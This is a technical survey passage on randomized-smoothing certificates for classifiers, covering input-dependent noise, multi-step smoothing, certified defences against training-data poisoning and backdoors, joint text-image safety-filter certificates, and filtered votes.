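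The certificate is again an ellipsoid, with half-axes σ√λ_j Φ⁻¹(ρ), where λ_j is the variance of the neighbours along the j-th principal direction. Niazi and colleagues prove that the estimated ellipsoid approaches one aligned with the data's local geometry if the neighbours are many and all close. With a poor estimate, the certificate would still hold for that fixed noise, but the certified changes would be less natural.

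They tested the method on 100 photographs from CelebA, a dataset of celebrity portraits, with a network that detects smiles and had no training on noise. The usual comparison at equal σ is misleading here, because the scaled noise is much smaller. An appendix therefore compares noises of equal length. These are the results at σ = 1:

| Noise | Typical length | Certified accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
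| Isotropic | 388 | 45 |
| Isotropic, shortened to match | 60 | 47 |
| Isotropic within the neighbours' directions | 60 | 82 |
| Scaled by the neighbours' covariance | 60 | 86 |

Most of the gain comes from restricting the noise to directions in which the neighbours vary. Matching their variances adds four percentage points. That is a small difference on 100 images, but it has the same sign at all the larger noise levels. The 45% in the first row comes from a classifier that almost always predicts "no smile". These percentages include every correct prediction with a positive radius, however small.

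The noise covers at most 500 of the input's 150,528 dimensions, and the certificate covers only those. A change to a single pixel almost always has a component outside them. The certified region therefore contains no ℓ2 ball of any size, and a small ordinary adversarial perturbation can fall outside it.

### Volume or the smallest half-axis

The smallest half-axis is the right measure against an ℓ2 attacker who can choose any direction, because the attacker will choose the worst one. Volume depends on the product of all the half-axes, so in thousands of dimensions one short half-axis hardly affects it. Suppose a CIFAR-10 certificate has a half-axis of 0.01 in one direction and 0.51 in the other 3,071. Its volume is more than 10^24 times that of a ball of radius 0.5, but its ℓ2 radius is only 0.01.

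An ℓ∞ attacker has to be considered separately. If the ellipsoid has half-axes a₁, …, a_d along the pixel axes, an attack that changes every number by r stays inside as long as

r² (1/a₁² + … + 1/a_d²) < 1.

In the example, this gives an ℓ∞ radius a quarter smaller than the ball's if the short axis belongs to a single colour value. Hong and colleagues multiply the isotropic ℓ∞ radius by the smallest scale, which is valid but would give a radius 50 times smaller than the ball's. Their ℓ∞ radii are therefore much smaller than they need to be for Gaussian noise with very uneven scales.

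A certified region's share of the cube's volume is the probability that an image picked uniformly at random falls inside it. Such an image would practically never land in a certified region, since even the projected method's median region fills only 10^−3175 of the cube. Volume is useful as a measure of protection against an attacker mainly under Eiras and colleagues' original condition that the new region contains the old one. Any added volume is then a real gain, even if it does not improve worst-case robustness.

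The usefulness of a certificate depends on which perturbations matter to the user. Projected smoothing certifies unlimited changes in directions where images hardly vary, so its region has infinite volume before clipping to the cube. Manifold smoothing certifies changes only in directions where similar images do vary, and its region has zero volume in the full space. Comparing volumes would therefore favor projected smoothing even for a user who wants protection against natural changes in a face. If the relevant changes are known in advance, one can test each change v directly by checking whether vᵀΣ⁻¹v is below Φ⁻¹(ρ)² or, for projected smoothing, whether the retained part of v is shorter than the certified radius.

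## Noise that varies with the input, 2020–2026

Choosing the noise separately for each image can raise certified accuracy, but the usual guarantee no longer holds, because an attack that changes the image can also change the noise. Researchers have tried to restore the guarantee by storing earlier answers, by letting the noise change only very slowly as the input changes, and by proving that the choice of noise stays the same near the input.

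### Tuning σ for each image

Any single σ is a compromise between small and large radii, and the best σ also differs between images. An image far from any class boundary keeps its majority class under wide noise, which gives it a large radius, but an image near a boundary is classified correctly only under narrow noise. In *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) found that the σ giving the largest certified radius varied substantially between CIFAR-10 test images.

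Alfarra, Bibi and colleagues (2020), in *Data-Dependent Randomized Smoothing*, proposed finding this σ when the image arrives. Their method solves

maximize over σ: (σ/2) ( Φ⁻¹(p_A(σ)) − Φ⁻¹(p_B(σ)) ),

where p_A(σ) and p_B(σ) are the average scores of the top two classes under noise of size σ. It climbs towards a maximum in small gradient steps, most often with a single noisy copy of the image per step. The standard procedure then calculates the radius from 100,000 fresh copies. The search is cheap, raising the average certification time from 1.6 to 1.8 seconds on CIFAR-10 and from 110 to 136 seconds on ImageNet.

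These are the certified accuracies in percent for networks trained on Gaussian noise:

| Dataset and noise | r = 0.5 | r = 1.0 | r = 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, fixed σ | 40 | 20 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10, σ tuned per image | 48 | 28 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10, σ also tuned during training | 50 | 29 | 1 |
| ImageNet, fixed σ | 49 | 37 | 19 |
| ImageNet, σ tuned per image | 54 | 42 | 23 |
| ImageNet, σ also tuned during training | 58 | 42 | 25 |

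### When a neighbour chooses other noise

Tuning σ for each input causes the same problem as *UniCR*'s per-image noise. The certificate assumes the same noise at x and x + v, but the classifier runs a new search at x + v and may find a different σ and return a different answer, even inside the certified radius. Alfarra and colleagues acknowledge this.

Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann (2022), in *Intriguing Properties of Input-Dependent Randomized Smoothing*, constructed a simple case in which the input is a point in the plane and the base classifier returns "inside" within distance 1 of the origin and "outside" elsewhere. At the point (50, 0), wider noise keeps increasing the certified radius, so the search raises σ until it reaches its step limit. If it stops at σ = 20, only about 0.005% of the noise lands in the disc, and the formula gives a radius of 77.

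The origin is only 50 away from (50, 0), so by the certificate it should also be classified as "outside". But a search that starts at the origin with σ = 0.25 lowers σ, because narrower noise gives a larger radius there, and the classifier returns "inside". The certificate would be correct if the classifier used σ = 20 everywhere, since 99.9% of such noise added at the origin lands outside the disc, but it is false for the classifier that tunes σ at each input.

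The same objection applies to the per-image noises in the previous section. Hong and colleagues agree that the original and the attacked input must have the same noise distribution, and their UCAN certificate uses the noise generated from the clean image for both. A deployed system would have to generate the noise from whatever image it receives, so UCAN's large gains with per-image noise don't carry over to such a system without a further proof. Niazi and colleagues state that their guarantee keeps the covariance fixed at x and does not re-estimate it at nearby inputs. The guarantee is meaningful as a measure of how stable the answer is around a known photograph, but it doesn't protect a system that looks up new neighbours for every altered photograph.

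### A memory of earlier answers

Alfarra and colleagues repaired the guarantee by making the classifier remember its answers. For every input, it stores the predicted class and the certified ball. When a new input arrives, there are three cases:

- If the new ball overlaps only balls of the same class, the classifier stores it unchanged.
- If the new input lies inside a stored ball of another class, it takes that ball's class, and its own ball shrinks to fit inside the stored one.
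- If the new input lies outside a stored ball of another class but the two balls overlap, the new ball shrinks until they no longer do.

Eiras and colleagues extended this method to ANCER's stretched regions.

By construction, stored balls with different answers never overlap, but the answers now depend on the order of the queries. In the disc example, if (50, 0) comes first, its ball of radius 77 covers the origin, and a later query at the origin gets the wrong answer, "outside". If the origin comes first with σ = 0.25, it keeps the answer "inside" and a ball of radius 0.85, and the ball around (50, 0) shrinks to a radius of about 49.

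The memory protects a photograph if the clean version arrives before the altered one. An attacker can exploit this by submitting the altered version first. The classifier then tunes σ to that version and may reserve a ball that gives the clean photograph the wrong class too.

The stored data and the number of comparisons also grow with every query. Súkeník and colleagues add that two phones with the same classifier would have to share their memories, or one phone could contradict the other's certificate. Restarting the system erases the memory, so the guarantees from the previous session no longer hold. Súkeník and colleagues raise similar objections to a 2021 method by Wang and colleagues, which divides the input space into regions and assigns one σ to each.

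In Alfarra and colleagues' experiments, the memory never changed an answer or a radius, because no two balls with different answers overlapped. The accuracies in the table are therefore those of the unrepaired method. Alfarra and colleagues attribute the lack of conflicts partly to the large distances between test images. Those distances also meant that the test could not detect radii that were too large. According to Súkeník and colleagues, every CIFAR-10 test image could be given a radius of 4 or 5 without creating conflicts. Alfarra and colleagues had correctly argued that arbitrarily large radii would cause conflicts as more inputs arrived, but 10,000 well-separated images are too few to show this.

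### The worst error region with two noise levels

Súkeník and colleagues asked what one can guarantee without a memory when σ is a fixed function of the input. Suppose that the classifier uses σ₀ at the original input x₀ and σ₁ at the attacked input x₁ = x₀ + v. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the worst errors lie where the likelihood ratio is highest. Its logarithm at a noisy image z is

d log(σ₀/σ₁) + ‖z − x₀‖₂²/(2σ₀²) − ‖z − x₁‖₂²/(2σ₁²).

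With equal noise levels, the squared terms in z cancel, which leaves the familiar half-space. Otherwise they remain, and the boundary is a sphere. If σ₁ is smaller than σ₀, the ratio falls off far from the input, so the worst error region is a ball. Its centre lies beyond x₁, at

x₀ + v σ₀²/(σ₀² − σ₁²).

If σ₁ is larger, the noise around the attacked input is relatively more common far away, so the region is everything outside a ball centred on the opposite side of x₀. As σ₁ approaches σ₀, the centre moves to infinity and the ball's surface flattens into the plane bounding the half-space.

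The probability of a ball under Gaussian noise follows the non-central chi-squared distribution. This is the distribution of the squared length of a standard Gaussian vector after adding a fixed offset. Write F(t; a) for the probability that this squared length is at most t when the offset has squared length a. For σ₁ below σ₀ and a ball of radius R, the error probabilities are

before the attack: F( R²/σ₀² ; σ₀²‖v‖₂²/(σ₀² − σ₁²)² ),

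after the attack: F( R²/σ₁² ; σ₁²‖v‖₂²/(σ₀² − σ₁²)² ).

Setting the first probability equal to 1 − ρ determines R. The answer at x₁ is safe if the second probability is below 1/2. When σ₁ is greater than σ₀, the calculation is the same except that each error probability is one minus the probability of the ball.

### Why σ may change only slowly

In high dimension, a small difference in σ can invalidate the certificate even if the image doesn't change. On CIFAR-10, the length of Gaussian noise varies by only about 1.3% between draws, so two noise levels that differ by 5% produce thin shells that barely overlap. A base classifier that errs only on unusually short noise vectors can have ρ = 0.999 at σ₀ and fail most of the time at 0.95σ₀.

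Súkeník and colleagues turned this into a theorem. Let s = σ₁²/σ₀² be below 1. If

log s + 1 − s < 2 log(1 − ρ)/d,

then no certificate based on ρ can cover x₁, however close it is to x₀. A similar condition holds when σ₁ is larger than σ₀. Estimating the runner-up's probability separately does not remove the dependence on d.

The table shows the smallest ratio σ₁/σ₀ that the theorem does not rule out. The exact limit for CIFAR-10 comes from the chi-squared distribution with v = 0.

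| | ρ = 0.9 | ρ = 0.99 | ρ = 0.999 | ρ = 0.99993 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, theorem | 0.973 | 0.961 | 0.953 | 0.945 |
| CIFAR-10, exact | 0.984 | 0.970 | 0.961 | 0.952 |
| ImageNet, theorem | 0.997 | 0.995 | 0.994 | 0.993 |

These limits apply at zero distance, and a longer attack leaves less room for σ to change. In high dimension, a normal approximation to the two chi-squared probabilities gives a simple rule for small changes Δσ. The answer at x₁ is safe if

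(‖v‖₂/σ₀)² + 2d(Δσ/σ₀)² < Φ⁻¹(ρ)².

On CIFAR-10, changing σ by 1% uses up as much of the certificate as an attack of length 0.78σ would on its own. With σ₀ = 0.5 and ρ = 0.999, constant noise certifies a radius of 1.55. Varying noise can certify even a radius of 1 only if σ at that distance stays within about 3% of 0.5.

The rule also shows that, for a given σ₀ and ρ, varying σ never enlarges the radius. Súkeník and colleagues proved this exactly. Any gain must come from choosing a better σ₀ for the image.

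### A slowly varying σ on real images

To certify a whole ball, one needs to know how much σ can change inside it. Súkeník and colleagues require a rate κ such that

|log σ(x) − log σ(y)| ≤ κ‖x − y‖₂ for all inputs x and y.

At distance R from x₀, the noise level then lies between σ₀e^(−κR) and σ₀e^(κR). They proved that only these two extremes need checking, because any level between them is less harmful. The certified radius is the largest R up to which both extremes keep the worst error below 1/2. By the approximate rule above, it is about

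R ≈ σ₀Φ⁻¹(ρ) / √(1 + 2dκ²σ₀²).

On CIFAR-10 with κ = 0.01, the loss compared with constant noise is 0.4% at σ₀ = 0.12 but 7% at σ₀ = 0.5. With κ = 0.02, the losses are 2% and 21%, respectively.

Even at these rates, the noise level varies little. Images in the CIFAR-10 cube are at most about 55 apart, so at κ = 0.01 the noise levels of any two differ by less than a factor of 1.75.

Súkeník and colleagues based σ on the distance from x to the training data:

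σ(x) = σ_b exp( κ(D(x) − m) ),

where D(x) is the average distance to the 20 nearest training images, σ_b is a base noise level and m is a constant, set to 5 on CIFAR-10. They reasoned that isolated images tend to lie farther from class boundaries and can tolerate more noise, while boundaries often run through dense clusters. D(x) changes by at most the distance the image moves, so the function satisfies the condition with rate κ.

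On CIFAR-10 and MNIST, this noise gave better certified accuracy than constant noise at base levels of 0.12 and 0.25 but was generally worse at 0.50, as the formula for the radius would suggest. Most of the improvement was at radii just above the sampling cap of constant noise, because images with a larger σ(x) have a higher cap. Ordinary accuracy did not change significantly. On CIFAR-10 at κ = 0.01, it was 85.2% with this noise and 85.1% with constant noise at the lowest noise level, and 67.3% and 67.4% at the highest.

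The design worked better on artificial data that suited it, where the two classes met in a dense region around a narrow cone. In two dimensions, it raised ordinary accuracy from 94.3% to 96.0%. In 400 dimensions, where the rate had to be much lower, accuracy stayed at 62.3%. The method did not run on ImageNet because the chi-squared calculation became numerically unstable.

### Dual Randomized Smoothing

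Sun and colleagues avoid both the memory and the slow variation by letting σ jump between a few values and certifying that no jump occurs near the input. Their Dual Randomized Smoothing is a different method from the one of the same name in *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024). It uses two smoothed models:

1. A noise selector treats the choice of σ as a classification problem. On CIFAR-10, its classes are 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0. It is an ordinary smoothed classifier with a fixed noise level of 1.0, so the standard certificate gives a radius R_σ within which its choice cannot change.
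2. An image classifier smoothed with the chosen σ predicts the class and has its own certified radius R_c.

The final radius is the smaller of R_σ and R_c. Within R_σ, the selector chooses the same σ for every altered image, and within R_c, the classifier predicts the same class with that σ. If the selector chooses σ = 0.5 with R_σ = 1.3 and the classifier has R_c = 0.9, the system certifies a radius of 0.9.

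Each certificate can fail by chance, so Sun and colleagues allow each a failure probability of 0.0005, for a total of at most 0.001. This reduces the classifier's radius only slightly, for example from 0.828 to 0.827 with 100,000 samples, σ = 1 and an estimated probability of 0.8.

Dual Randomized Smoothing avoids Súkeník and colleagues' limit because that limit concerns neighbours with different noise levels, and the method never certifies across such a difference. Sun and colleagues instead credit their proof, which uses the slope of the vote rather than the Neyman–Pearson lemma. But when σ is constant throughout the ball, the lemma gives the usual half-space and the same radius. Because σ changes in jumps, an image close to a border between two choices of σ gets only a small R_σ, however confident the image classifier is.

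Adaptive multi-step smoothing, covered in the next section, instead divides a fixed noise budget between successive steps.

To train the selector, Sun and colleagues estimate the certified radius for each training image at each candidate σ, using only 100 noisy copies. The selector learns from soft labels that give more weight to noise levels with larger radii, so it can treat two choices with similar radii as nearly equal. They train it further to make its choices more stable under noise, because otherwise R_σ often limits the final radius. They then retrain the image classifier on images with the selected noise.

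### What Dual Randomized Smoothing gains

In the CIFAR-10 results below, every method uses a diffusion model to clean the noisy images before classification. The entries are certified accuracies in percent. Multiscale is a 2024 method by Jeong and Shin that uses the largest σ at which it can certify the image.

| Noise | r = 0 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.75 | r = 1.25 | r = 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.25 | 87 | 57 | 35 | 0 | 0 |
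| σ = 0.5 | 73 | 49 | 38 | 20 | 0 |
| σ = 1.0 | 48 | 32 | 25 | 14 | 5 |
| Multiscale | 77 | 39 | 28 | 16 | 5 |
| Dual Randomized Smoothing | 71 | 45 | 34 | 18 | 7 |

Sun and colleagues report relative improvements over Multiscale of 15.6% at radius 0.5 and 20.0% at radius 0.75, or about six percentage points each. A fixed σ of 0.5 with an unretrained classifier still does better than the retrained dual method at every radius in the table up to 1.25, but it certifies no images at radius 2, where the dual method certifies some. With the same unretrained classifier as the fixed-noise rows, the dual method certified 13% of images at radius 1.25 and 4% at radius 2, slightly less than σ = 1.0.

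When Sun and colleagues gave the selector a fourth option, σ = 0.75, certified accuracy fell at every radius, probably because the best σ became harder to predict and to certify. Removing σ = 1.0 raised certified accuracy at radius 0.5 from 41% to 48% with the unretrained classifier, but left no inputs certified at radius 1.75 or above. Choosing the set of candidates therefore involves a tradeoff between small and large radii, much as choosing a single σ does.

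The ImageNet results, with candidates of 0.5 and 1.0, are similar:

| Noise | r = 0 | r = 0.5 | r = 1.0 | r = 1.5 | r = 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.5 | 74 | 64 | 52 | 35 | 0 |
| σ = 1.0 | 56 | 48 | 37 | 29 | 24 |
| Multiscale | 75 | 56 | 41 | 31 | 25 |
| Dual Randomized Smoothing | 74 | 61 | 48 | 34 | 17 |

The dual method beats Multiscale by three to seven points at radii from 0.5 to 1.5 but is eight points behind at radius 2. A fixed σ of 0.5 is slightly better than the dual method at every radius up to 1.5.

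Certifying a CIFAR-10 image with 10,000 noisy copies took 22.6 seconds on average, compared with 14.1 seconds for standard smoothing. Training requires more computation on ImageNet, where computing the selector's training labels alone took 42 hours on 128 GPUs.

The selector can also choose between separately trained classifiers, one for each noise level. The guarantee still holds because every image within R_σ goes to the same classifier. On CIFAR-10, replacing the two classifiers with stronger ones specialized for σ = 0.25 and σ = 1.0 improved the combined system without any change to the certificate.

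## Certificates for combined noise, mixed data and bounded domains, 2024–2026

Some systems add noise in several steps, randomize the training data as well as the test image, or classify a text and an image together. None of these has a simple radius formula of its own, but the general frameworks apply if one can compute the likelihood ratio or bound the divergences between the original and shifted noise. If a system discards unsuitable noisy copies, the usual formula can give too large a radius.

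### Noise added in several steps

Lyu, Shaikh and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Randomized Smoothing*, certify classifiers that take several noisy measurements of an image, each of which can depend on the results of the earlier ones. They use a version of differential privacy based on the same hypothesis test as the Neyman–Pearson certificate. Let T(α) be the lowest possible rate of missed attacks when the rate of false alarms is α. The base classifier's errors act as the alarms, so the winner's vote after the attack is at least T(1 − ρ). For Gaussian noise and an attack of length r,

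T(α) = Φ( Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − r/σ ),

which leads to the usual radius.

The advantage of this form is a simple rule for combining steps. Gaussian steps with noise levels σ₁, …, σ_k give the same guarantee as a single step with noise level σ, where

1/σ² = 1/σ₁² + … + 1/σ_k².

Two steps with σ = 0.71 therefore count as one with σ = 0.5. Averaging two independent noisy copies of the image would give the same σ, so the guarantee is no weaker when the second step depends on the first. It holds because the second step adapts to the noisy output of the first, and the certificate already bounds how much an attack can change that output.

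Lyu and colleagues defended against an ℓ∞ adversary in two steps. The first step adds noise to the image, and a network turns the result into a mask w, with a weight between 0 and 1 for each input number. The second step multiplies the original image by the mask and adds fresh noise. An attack that changes every number by r moves the masked image by r‖w‖₂, compared with r√d for the full image, so the second noise can be smaller by a factor of ‖w‖₂/√d. If the mask keeps a quarter of the numbers and sets the rest to zero, the second noise can be halved.

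For a given ρ, the ℓ∞ radius is still σΦ⁻¹(ρ)/√d, so masking helps only by making the image clearer and raising ρ. Masking gives no such advantage against an ℓ2 adversary, who can put the whole change into the numbers the mask keeps.

The gain depends on how much of the image is irrelevant. On CelebA portraits, certified accuracy for detecting an open mouth rose from 45% to 79% at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.004 (about 1/255). On ImageNet, it rose only from 48.9% to 50.5% at a radius of 0.001. Certification took about twice as long as with standard smoothing. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* applies the same approach to the steps of a diffusion model that add fresh noise. The strength of each step's guarantee can depend on earlier steps, as long as the total stays within a limit set in advance.

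### Poisoned training data

In a poisoning attack, an attacker alters the training data, which can change a classifier's answers even if the test image is untouched. In a backdoor attack, the attacker alters both the training data and the test image. Rose and Oprea consider an attacker who can alter at most m of n training images, each by at most ε in a chosen norm. The attacker may also change those images' labels or alter the test image.

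The defence draws k training images at random with replacement, adds noise to their pixels and trains a network on the result. It can also randomize the labels and add noise to the test image. Repeating this gives thousands of networks, which vote on the class. The base classifier is now the whole training and prediction procedure, and ρ is the probability that it returns the winning class.

The combined noise distribution is a mixture with one component for each of the n^k possible draws. Rose and Oprea pair each component with the one for the same draw after the attack. The divergence between the mixtures before and after the attack is at most the average divergence between paired components. The bound for each pair depends only on s, the number of altered images in the draw, so the n^k components fall into k + 1 groups.

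For Gaussian noise and an ℓ2 limit, s altered images move the drawn training data by a Euclidean distance of at most ε√s. The bound on the divergence is therefore

τ = Σ P(s) · D( ε√s/σ ), with s running from 0 to k.

Here P(s) is the binomial probability of drawing s altered images in k draws, where each draw is an altered image with probability m/n, and D(r) is the divergence between two Gaussians that are r standard deviations apart. For a backdoor attack that also changes the test image by up to ε′, √(ε²s + ε′²) replaces ε√s.

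Rose and Oprea used k = 100 and σ = 0.5 on MNIST. If an attacker changes 1% of the training images by a length of up to 1, about 37% of draws with these settings contain no altered image, 37% contain one and 18% contain two. The total variation distance is 0.68 for one altered image and 0.84 for two, and the average over all draws is 0.48. With two classes, this average certifies the answer if ρ is above 0.98, and the best hockey-stick divergence lowers the requirement to 0.96. Without pixel noise, one must assume that a single altered image can change a network's answer. Since 63% of draws contain at least one, no value of ρ would be high enough to certify the answer.

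### Divergences for each noise

The same calculation works for other noises once their divergences are known. The table gives the Rényi divergence of order a > 1 and the hockey-stick divergence for t ≥ 1:

| Noise | Size of the attack | Rényi | Hockey-stick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | r = Euclidean length divided by σ | ar²/2 | Φ(r/2 − (log t)/r) − tΦ(−r/2 − (log t)/r) |
| Uniform on a cube | θ = share of the shifted cube outside the original | infinite | θ |
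| Laplace | one number changes by uλ | log[ (a e^((a−1)u) + (a−1) e^(−au)) / (2a−1) ] / (a−1) | max(1 − √t e^(−u/2), 0) |
| Random flips | c values change | c log[ p₊^a p₋^(1−a) + p₋^a p₊^(1−a) + p₀ ] / (a−1) | Σ P_j max(1 − t(p₋/p₊)^j, 0) |

In the last row, p₊ is the probability that a value stays the same, p₋ is the probability that it becomes one particular other value, and p₀ = 1 − p₊ − p₋. P_j is the probability that, after the attack, the noisy data match the altered values in j more places than they match the original ones.

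With Gaussian noise on the pixels and random flips of the labels, the likelihood ratio for the labels takes only a few values, so the combined divergence is a weighted sum of Gaussian hockey-stick divergences, Σ P_j H_{t(p₋/p₊)^j}.

Averaging over the draws makes the bound larger than necessary unless the noisy data reveal which images were drawn. Pixel noise partly hides which ones were drawn, so the certificate may understate the true robustness. For subsampling without noise, the framework gives the same certificate as earlier work.

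### Which noise worked best against poisoning

Rose and Oprea compared the noises on MNIST at equal σ, with 10,000 networks for each. Uniform noise was competitive only against an ℓ1 adversary, and only when the attacker altered less than 1.2% of the training images. Laplace noise was competitive only against an ℓ1 adversary at high poisoning rates, narrowly beating Gaussian noise from 1.5% upwards. Gaussian noise did best for ℓ2 and ℓ∞, as it had in Yang and colleagues' experiments on test-time attacks.

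Uniform noise fails for ℓ2, as it does at test time, because an evenly spread change leaves almost no overlap between the original and shifted cubes. The result for Laplace noise partly reflects a loose bound, which allows for a shift of the full length in 28 pixels of a single image at once. An exact bound would probably still favour the Gaussian, because an evenly spread change does about 1.41 times as much damage under Laplace noise as under Gaussian noise of the same σ. The ℓ1 comparison is less conclusive because it used only one σ, and uniform noise needed a larger σ than the others to certify large ℓ1 attacks at test time.

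Pixel noise helps only when the attacker is limited to small changes to each image. On MNIST, the certificate for changes of length 2 was nearly the same as the one for unlimited changes. Randomizing the labels improved on plain subsampling only in tasks with two classes.

Subsampling greatly improved certified accuracy against backdoor attacks. For telling handwritten 1s from 7s, certified accuracy was above 45% when the attacker altered 2% of the training images. With an earlier method that adds Gaussian noise to the whole training set, it fell to a trivial level when the attacker altered more than 0.5% of the images.

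### Combining different kinds of steps

Lyu and colleagues' rule is convenient when every step adds Gaussian noise, but it gives no practical way to combine arbitrary steps. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (Saxena, Schuchardt and colleagues, 2026) instead calculates each step's hockey-stick divergence for every t. These divergences contain the same information as T, and existing privacy software can combine them numerically.

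One of their examples has a simple formula. The defender divides the training data into N groups, trains one network on each and adds Gaussian noise to the test image. If the attacker alters R groups, the winner's vote after the attack is at least

(1 − R/N) · T( (1 − ρ)/(1 − R/N) ),

where T describes the noise on the test image. With ρ = 0.9 and 10 of 100 groups altered, the certified ℓ2 radius for the test image is 1.08σ, compared with 1.28σ for clean training data. The method also covers training that adds noise to each gradient step rather than to the data.

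### Text and images in one certificate

A safety filter may have to judge a caption and a picture together, since the two can be harmless separately but harmful in combination. Delattre and colleagues certify such a filter against an attacker who can change both. They randomly replace some of the caption's tokens (words or parts of words) and add Gaussian noise to the picture.

The two noises are independent, so the likelihood ratio for a noisy pair is the ratio for the text multiplied by the ratio for the picture. For each possible noisy text, the worst errors therefore fill a half-space of noisy pictures, and the same threshold t determines the boundary of every half-space. Let p(z) and p′(z) be the probabilities of the noisy text z before and after the attack, and let L(z) = p′(z)/p(z). For a picture attack of length r, one first finds the t that satisfies

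Σ p(z) Φ( r/(2σ) + (σ/r) log(t/L(z)) ) = ρ.

The winner's vote after the attack is then at least

Σ p′(z) Φ( −r/(2σ) + (σ/r) log(t/L(z)) ).

The first sum rises continuously with t, so a simple numerical search finds the threshold. The Gaussian noise on the picture prevents ties in the likelihood ratio, which would occur with text alone and require the fractional knapsack solution. Covering every allowed text attack requires either repeating the calculation for each one or using the symmetry of the token noise to identify the worst.

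Separate certificates for the text and the picture cannot simply be combined. Suppose the four cells in the earlier Neyman–Pearson example are four possible noisy texts, and ρ = 0.9. The text attack alone is harmless, and so is any picture attack shorter than 1.28σ. When both attacks happen together, the joint formula certifies the picture attack only up to 0.82σ.

Delattre and colleagues tested the method on memes that a safety model judged unsafe only when it saw the text and picture together. The attacker could append tokens to the text and change the picture. On average, the joint certificate covered a picture attack of length 3.76 and one appended token, compared with 3.99 for a picture attack alone. It certified an average of 3.07 appended tokens, compared with 3.26 for text noise alone. These averages come from 100 memes for which at least one method gave a useful certificate.

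The radii are large mainly because the filter flags a meme when the probability of an "unsafe" verdict exceeds 0.0046%, rather than 50%. Four such verdicts among 10,000 noisy copies are enough to flag it. Under this rule, a picture-only certificate at σ = 1 has a radius of 3.91 even when ρ is one half, where a majority vote would give zero. The low threshold also makes false alarms on harmless memes more likely. Even with this threshold, almost no memes had a certificate against five or more appended tokens.

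### Discarding noisy copies

Some systems discard noisy copies that fall outside an allowed set, or on which the classifier is unsure, and count votes only among the rest. Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets*, show why the usual radius can then be wrong. Let s_A(x) be the probability that a noisy copy of x is kept and receives class A, and let ζ(x) be the probability that it is kept. The vote among the kept copies is

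s_A(x)/ζ(x).

The Neyman–Pearson argument limits how fast s_A can change, because s_A is the probability of a fixed region under the noise. The argument does not apply to the ratio, because an attack also changes ζ. If the system discards nine out of ten copies and 90% of the rest receive class A, the vote is 0.9 but s_A is 0.09.

In a one-dimensional example with σ = 1, the system assigns class 0 to noisy values below −1 and class 1 to values above 1, and discards those in between. At x = −0.1, class 0 has 57.6% of the remaining votes, and the usual formula gives a radius of 0.19. But by symmetry the answer changes at x = 0, which is 0.1 away.

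The corrected certificate uses the probabilities before division. If s_A belongs to the winner and s_B to the runner-up, the radius is

R = (σ/2) ( Φ⁻¹(s_A) − Φ⁻¹(s_B) ).

Dividing both probabilities by ζ would not change which class is ahead, so this certifies the same classifier. In the example, s_A = Φ(−0.9) and s_B = Φ(−1.1), which gives exactly 0.1. In practice, one estimates both probabilities as fractions of all copies, including the discarded ones.

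Khilji and colleagues proved that if the allowed set is convex, the usual radius remains valid when votes are counted only among the noisy copies inside the set. The cube of valid pixel values is convex, but discarding copies outside it is impractical in high dimension. Even for a uniformly mid-grey CIFAR-10 image at σ = 0.25, only about one noisy copy in 10^62 would lie inside the cube. Clipping the pixel values instead also keeps the radius valid, because clipping is a fixed operation that can be treated as part of the base classifier.

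For sets that are not convex, a bound on the variance of the kept noise can also give a certificate. If that variance is at most σ² in every direction, wherever the noise is centred, Li and colleagues' Rényi bound applies directly to the votes among the kept copies. On 2,000 images similar to those in CIFAR-10, with a filter chosen to meet this condition, the Rényi bound correctly certified 892 at ℓ2 radius 0.2, compared with 725 for the corrected formula and 948 for ordinary smoothing without a filter.

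Khilji and colleagues also examined a published CIFAR-10 system that keeps only noisy copies on which the classifier is more than 90% confident. At ℓ2 radius 0.5, the system's own formula gave a certified accuracy of 60%. The corrected formula gave 32%, lower than the 39% the same network reached without the filter. In a separate test, they found attacks within the originally claimed radius that changed the system's answer on 12 of 128 images.
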